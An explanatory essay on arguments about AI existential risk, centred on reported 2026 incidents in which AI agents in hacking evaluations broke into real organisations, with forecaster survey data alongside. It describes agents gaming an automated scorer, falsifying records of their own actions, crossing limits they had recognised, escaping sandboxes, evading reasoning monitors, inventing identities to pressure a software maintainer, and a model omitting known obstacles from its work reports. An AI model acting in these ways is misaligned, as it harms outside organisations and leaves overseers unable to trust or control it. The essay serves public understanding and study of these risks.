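Superintelligence would still pose a danger even if someone could fully explain why it would stay under human control. Nielsen argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence gives to whoever directs it, whether a machine or a person. People who find a robot takeover implausible may therefore dismiss existential risk too early.

Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists. Its leaders came to believe that they should bring about the end of the world, and the group made several attacks with chemical and biological weapons. Police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, according to a historian he quotes, but the attacks themselves killed only dozens. The group lacked the competence to do more, and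 an obedient superintelligence could supply it.

Developers can train a system to refuse such requests. Nielsen doubts that this would be enough, because others could build systems without these restrictions or cheaply remove them from existing ones. He cites an experiment in which retraining a downloadable model for a few hundred dollars made it much more helpful with questions about dangerous pathogens.

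How bad this would be depends on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that there may be a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to destroy civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". If one exists, and one person in ten million would use it, that is about 830 people today. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year, the yearly chance that at least one would succeed is about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why a few people could matter so much.

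Restricting access would lower that number, but it would also give those who kept it an enormous advantage over everyone else. Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that a government able to replace its soldiers, officials and taxpayers with machines could hold power without most people's cooperation. An obedient superintelligence would make this easier, because it would not refuse an order as a soldier might. The result could be a permanent dictatorship, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

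Nielsen thinks the best skeptical reply is that defenders would have superintelligent help too, and that institutions would respond to smaller problems as they arose, as governments did when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He answers that AI might advance too quickly for institutions to keep up, and that attacking can be much easier than defending. Both arguments are reasonable, and the evidence doesn't settle which is right, because nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen says that an acquaintance he greatly respects thinks it extremely unlikely, and that neither of them can prove the other wrong.

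He also argues that people who work on alignment may speed up the arrival of capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands, because they make AI systems more reliable and easier to sell. This doesn't make alignment research a mistake, since a powerful system that nobody can control is also dangerous. But a skeptic who expects alignment to succeed still has to explain what would stop the owners of an aligned superintelligence, or a thief who copied it, from using it against everyone else.

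## What the incidents and safety tests of 2025 and 2026 show about control

Developers already use weaker versions of most of the mechanisms that skeptics propose. They train AI agents to behave well, limit what the agents can reach and monitor what they do. Laboratory experiments in 2025 showed that models can learn to cheat. In the summer of 2026, agents attacked real companies during tests of their hacking ability. The agents were not superintelligent and the tests had serious faults, so people who accept the same facts draw very different conclusions.

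### The attack on Hugging Face

In a typical hacking test, an agent has to break into a computer and bring back a piece of secret data called a flag, and a program called a scorer checks the result. Developers want to know what a model could do for a criminal, so they often switch off the safeguards that would block dangerous activity.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test like this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give a detailed outside account of what followed. The three researchers, from METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. In outline, this is what happened:

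1. Some of the tasks were impossible, though nobody had intended this. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.
2. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. They soon worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and reject flags they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.
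4. The agents organised large projects to deceive the scorer. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others divided them up further.
5. By 11 July, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Agents that joined the attack wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Another agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The agents also studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

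The investigation covered so much material that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they say those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, but Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

### Three more organisations, and a software project

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the test environment.

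| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into one company in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then concluded that it was still in a simulation |
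| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic found this encouraging, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, however, it had identified two recurring alignment problems in a follow-up assessment. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

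The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

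In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence that these incidents caused real-world harm.

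Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) stresses that AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and points out that Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards. Faulty instructions also led some agents to conclude that the exercise had no permitted solution. But in other runs, agents crossed the limits even though they had the instructions needed to solve the exercise properly.

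Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs and in about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic searched. The settings differed too much to derive a general rate from these figures. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

How long people took to notice is better evidence about control. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. Anthropic didn't find its earliest incidents, which dated from April, until late July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. AISI was much faster. The activity there began on 25 July, a security alert revealed it on 28 July, and staff stopped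 all the runs within an hour. But the alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

### Jerry Kaplan and the case for poor security

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has suggested that AI may already have reached something like AGI. But he considers extinction from AI about as serious a worry as aliens landing tomorrow. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he called the Hugging Face incident "a total failure of the test environment" and said "incompetence and negligence" came to mind.

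Kaplan compares switching off a model's safety controls to cutting a car's brake line to see what happens. He considers the test reasonable but says nobody should be shocked when the car crashes. He also objects to describing the agents as a horde of hackers, because he says they were one program that OpenAI ran many times in parallel to save time. He accepts that AI products can do a lot of damage and need proper testing, just as a toy maker has to check whether a child could choke on a toy.

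A columnist at TechCentral.ie likewise blames appalling information security, both in the test environment and in industry generally, and asks why there was no "air gap" (complete physical separation from outside networks).

A lot of evidence supports this reading. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, Anthropic gave them false information about their surroundings, and AISI gave them internet access without adequate monitoring. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. AISI also says the agents were trying to complete the exercise.

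However, instrumental convergence can apply to an assigned task as well as to a goal of the AI's own. Kaplan's argument works well against the science-fiction story of machines that rebel, but less well against Carlsmith's argument. Poor security explains how the agents could reach real companies, but it doesn't explain or excuse Opus 4.7 continuing after it recognised that its target was real.

It is also not very reassuring that many of the agents were copies. If a thousand different programs are running, a flaw in one of them may affect only that one. If they are all the same program, the flaw may affect all of them at once. (OpenAI was actually running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent internal one.)

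### The case for a warning shot

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her own view in Planned Obsolescence, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and saying it might be the last one people get. Her side is worried most by the fact that agents crossed limits they had recognised, coordinated on a large scale and tried to hide the evidence, while the company running them didn't know.

AISI wrote that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier gives such conduct a less alarming name, "genie behavior", which suggests a wish that comes true in a way nobody wanted.

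The agents in OpenAI's test were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer, while the agent in AISI's test tried to deceive people. Neither case shows a long-term plan to escape human control. But an agent that can falsify its records to fool a scorer can also mislead an employee who relies on those records.

Both readings fit what happened, because the security was poor and the agents were reckless, but they have different implications for the future. If poor security was the main problem, competent engineers can solve it with tools they already have. If the main problem is that training produces agents willing to cross limits, better security will help only as long as the agents can't get around it.

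### Evidence that would separate the readings

METR has proposed questions for investigators to ask after such incidents. They include, according to The Decoder, whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. The table adds other tests and what the incidents have shown so far.

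| Test | Result that would favour poor security | Result that would favour a deeper problem | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give agents solvable tasks and explicit limits | They stay within the limits | They still cross them | Some of AISI's agents had what they needed and still went too far, but AISI had set no explicit limits on contacting people |
| Let agents discover that a target is real | They stop | They continue | One of three Claude models stopped |
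| Watch what agents do once their task is complete | They stop seeking access | They keep or extend their access | Anthropic saw no sign of independent goals |
| Remove the cause in training | The behaviour disappears in new situations too | It returns in another form | Newer Claude models do better in one test, though they also suspect tests more often |

In the test in the last row, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to cut a program off from other systems. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The figure was 21% for Mythos 5.1, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2,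 released in November.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce the behaviour quickly. But Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. If a model left the sandbox in 39% of scenarios when it didn't suspect a test, and never when it did, it would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios for suspicion alone to lower the rate to 3.1%. That seems high, so some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody can say how much without knowing how often the models suspect a test without saying so.

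OpenAI has the same difficulty. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz therefore argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

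Researchers also need to know how many incidents nobody has found. They can estimate this by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose each team finds 20 incidents, and 16 of them are on both lists. Each team has found 80% of the other's incidents, which suggests there are about 25 in total. Together they have found 24, so they have probably missed only one. But this estimate will be too low if some agents hide their activity well enough to fool both teams, and those are the agents people would most want to find.

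### Pauses, repairs and risk ratings

Developers responded to the incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. For two weeks the company paused the training of its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

The next failure came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, for 11 days. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted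 internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, which a more capable agent might find.

Later that month, METR and Redwood described further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That number suggests that the famous incidents were not the only ones, though it doesn't show how serious the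 activity was.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Holding back a finished model is evidence that a company can act on a bad test result. But the communication problem remained, since GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

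Anthropic changed its assessment of its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The rating was still "low" when Mythos 5.2 came out in November.

That rating applies to Anthropic's present models, and "low" is not a number, which limits its value to a skeptic who cites it as an expert judgement that the danger is small. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report also lists limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.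 When the report came out, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of AISI's incident.

Outside checks were weak at first. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. Since October, Anthropic has given six METR employees much better access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they have office space and access to internal tools, and can publish without the company's approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks.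 Unlike those inspectors, METR has no legal power over the company.

### Whether society is correcting course

Skeptics who trust institutions expect visible failures to lead to repairs, and several events in 2026 fit that expectation. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover its own incidents. AISI began building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. While training Mythos 5.2, Anthropic deliberately limited improvements in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better model architectures. All of this happened within about four months, far faster than legislation usually moves.

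But the developers themselves decided when to stop and when to restart. The pauses lasted days or weeks, and the second was necessary because the changes made after the first incident had not prevented another. A company under greater financial pressure might not have paused.

Governments added few binding requirements for AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. American intelligence agencies can also examine advanced models before release, but TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, describes this arrangement as a voluntary partnership that President Trump chose over a strict mandate.

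Some states have gone further. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (October 2026) reported that developers must register from November 2026. But Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of the AI industry. He vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press, even though the heads of leading AI companies were by then asking for a slower pace.

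A skeptic can reply that a modest response is appropriate because the harm so far has been modest. A larger accident that people could recover from might bring a much firmer response. The response in 2026 shows that companies will repair faults they discover when the repairs delay them by a few weeks, but not that anyone could stop a company that wanted to continue, or several governments racing one another.

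### From these agents to more capable ones

The agents in these incidents made mistakes that helped people catch them. Those in OpenAI's test put a great deal of effort into getting around a check that apparently didn't exist. In AISI's test, the agent's unusual network traffic set off an alarm, and its invented identities failed to persuade the maintainer. In Anthropic's three incidents, the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. None of this came close to causing the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, let alone disempowering humanity.

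The fact that people stopped the agents is not very reassuring, because a more capable agent would make fewer of these mistakes. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Defenders will also improve, and may have better AI to help them, so the margin could grow or shrink.

The incidents bear most directly on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build. Suppose such incidents are twice as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Someone who began with Carlsmith's 40% probability for the premise should then move to 57%, which raises their estimate of the total risk from about 5% to 7%. A skeptic who began with 0.8% should move to 1.6%, which raises the total from 0.1% to 0.2%.

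Kaplan could say that careless testing would have produced these incidents whether or not the premise is true, so they should not change anyone's estimate of its probability. That is hard to reconcile with the agents that recognised a limit and crossed it anyway, so some increase seems right. But raising the probability from 40% to 99% would require the incidents to be about 150 times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false, and nothing in tests this badly run supports a ratio that large.

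## What forecasters and researchers estimate, and why they disagree

How much the incidents of 2026 should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on their starting estimate. Among people who have spent weeks on the question, some put the risk near 0.1% and others near 20%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who wrote the list of gaps in the argument for AI risk, also leads the largest surveys of AI researchers. Her group, AI Impacts, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

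*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

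AI Impacts did not publish the next survey, from December 2024, until September 2026. Across 1,489 answers, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

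The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move a median from 5% to 10%. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. Those who did answered before GPT-5 came out and before any AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, so the newest large survey is already out of date.

Other answers also depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It defines full automation of labour in almost the same way, but for occupations instead of tasks. Since occupations are made up of tasks, the two should arrive at about the same time. But in 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

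The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the forecast in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Such a large change in one year shows that the forecast was not very firm.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. As Kauk warns, the answers probably reflect published polls and developers' training choices, so they are not independent estimates.

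### Superforecasters and the 2026 panel

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at forecasting, so from June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought AI experts together with superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in short-term forecasting contests. About 170 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, including experts on other dangers such as pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, debated them in mixed groups and then forecast again.

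*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, though participants were offered incentives for persuasive arguments.

Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Both groups' forecasts were too late, and the superforecasters missed by more. That is a reason to trust them less about the pace of AI, but a weaker reason to doubt their view of extinction, which also depends on how people respond and how hard it is to kill everyone.

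The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, come from a standing panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, just before the summer's incidents. The panel gave estimates for two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

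| When they answered | Who | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 5% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | 10% |
| May–June 2026 | Experts, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
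| May–June 2026 | Experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 10% |

These figures do not form a trend, because the people, events and conditions differ. The closest comparison with the 2026 panel is another question from the 2022 tournament, about a catastrophe short of extinction, to which AI experts gave a probability of 12% and superforecasters 2.13%. The 2026 experts, a different group, gave a slightly lower estimate than the 2022 experts, even in the rapid scenario.

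Skeptics can point out that the median expert in 2026 thought mass death unlikely even when asked to imagine AI surpassing the best humans within four years. Someone more worried might respond that a 10% chance of more than 800 million deaths is very large, and that the question leaves out a future in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control.

Lower thresholds produce much higher probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave it a 62% chance and superforecasters 70%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Financial losses above $100 billion were enough to count as catastrophic, so a very expensive cyberattack could qualify.

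### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned people

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues tested both ideas in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

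The organisers chose 11 skeptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. They then looked for 11 people likely to put it above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. This second group was made up of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the results can't show how common either view is.

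The project lasted eight weeks. The skeptics read essays on the danger and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. Between calls, they argued on a private forum.

| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
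| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

Discussion changed the two groups' estimates very little. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not because of anything a skeptic had told them. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement.

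Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at most mental work by 2100, so that question doesn't explain their disagreement about the risk either. The skeptics expected AI to take much longer to get far ahead of people in every area, thought systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction, and had more faith in society's response. They also stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places. These skeptics were not relying on Marcus's or LeCun's doubts about language models.

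That last point matters because Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent dictatorship over eight billion people would not count. The 0.12% is therefore an estimate of the risk of extinction or such a collapse, and someone who shares it could still think that permanent disempowerment is much more likely.

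Many of the skeptics would also have disliked the word "negligible". One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to depend on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%.

### The events they said would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. They and the organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, mostly about events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, each person estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk if it happened.

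One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But for a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% × 1% is already 0.1%. So skeptics with very low estimates will find few events that they think are likely and that would also greatly raise their estimates.

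The table shows some of the events and their median forecasts. The medians come from the first round of quick forecasts, except the one for the METR question, which comes from longer work. Whether an event counts could depend on the exact terms of the question.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' chance | Concerned group's chance | Skeptics' risk if it happens | Concerned group's risk if it happens | Position in late 2026 |
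|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% | Agents have broken into companies, but the incident reports don't describe this combination |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 10% | 0.12% | 20% | Probably yes, given OpenAI's 722 manuscripts |
| Six-month pause | 3% | 5% | 0.09% | 9% | OpenAI's pauses lasted days or weeks |
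| A government requires tests before release | 10% | 80% | 0.10% | 21% | The American arrangement is voluntary |
| Two accidents with large and rising death tolls | 0.2% | 9% | 0.32% | 37% | No such pair of accidents |

The answers to the mathematics question are the most surprising. The skeptics thought success more likely than the concerned group did. Much of the argument about AI since 2023 has been about benchmarks of this kind, but the 22 people in the two groups had already said that such results would barely change their views.

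The skeptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour instead of long theoretical arguments. The attack on Hugging Face is much closer to such a demonstration than any test score, so it would be useful to ask the same 11 skeptics again. But even the full METR finding would have raised their median only to 1%, so the 2026 incidents probably haven't converted them.

### The next thousand years

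The groups' estimates were much closer when they were asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The harms included extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in people's average well-being below 4 out of 10.

This is the strongest evidence that some skepticism is about timing. However, Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the list of harms at once. Humanity could recover from losing half its population, so the 30% is not an estimate of existential risk.

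The 30% figure is still hard to reconcile with complacency about this century. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about 3.5% per century, roughly 30 times the skeptics' estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics must expect either that most of the danger comes later or that most of it falls short of near-extinction. Both views are coherent, but the first implies that the danger will grow, and preparing for it might take a long time.

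### Whether skeptics know the arguments

Eleven well-briefed skeptics may not resemble the average AI researcher. Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many did not know standard AI safety terms. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

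People who knew the terms were usually more worried. One term, scalable oversight, refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than people. Of those familiar with it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field describes two clusters of belief, that AI is a controllable tool and that it is an uncontrollable agent, and suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

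This may be true of some researchers, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Field also gave participants one of four short texts to read, three of which warned about the dangers of technology. Opinions barely changed, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a poor test of an argument, but the skeptics in the adversarial collaboration also changed their views very little after spending a median of 80 hours on the project.

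Field's email survey had a response rate of about 10%, so people interested in safety may be overrepresented. Even so, 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks. The two views are compatible, and many respondents seem to hold both.

### Where the chains of reasoning part

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast from 2018 to March 2026, and to sort each premise by type, such as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value. They then compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the others disappeared.

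| Type of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagreed about what would happen with AI and why. They rarely disagreed about its present state, although they discussed that most. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but their main disagreements are about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a disaster recoverable.

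The method has limits. In about three quarters of cases, the language models had to supply at least one premise the speaker left unsaid, and human coders checked only a sample of the results. Podcast guests are also not a random group. But the finding is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, which used a different method, and with the dispute between Kaplan and Cotra over the Hugging Face attack.

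### Personal estimates and changes of mind in 2026

People in the industry call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe their p(doom). Field cites two extremes, LeCun at effectively zero and Yampolskiy at 99%. Several of the newer figures in the table come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and from interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, which SMARTmania describes. Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, says its sample is not representative.

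| Person | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Human extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
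| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe from AI |

People who repeat the figures often leave out the conditions. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade". The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and Shendruk wrote "by 2030" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4% by the end of 2030.

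The most notable change of view in 2026 was Paul Christiano's. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method Pope had praised. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Christiano was never a skeptic. In 2023 he estimated a nearly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He seems to have changed his mind more about how soon a catastrophe could happen than about how likely it is.

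His statement also bears on one of the cruxes from 2023. The concerned group said their median would fall to 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds, which suggests they meant researchers becoming less concerned, but Christiano has become more concerned.

Meta's public position on AI capability has shifted too, from LeCun's doubts about language models to Wang's announcement that superintelligence is arriving, though the announcement did not include a probability of disaster. Pinker made a smaller concession when he admitted that he had underestimated language models.

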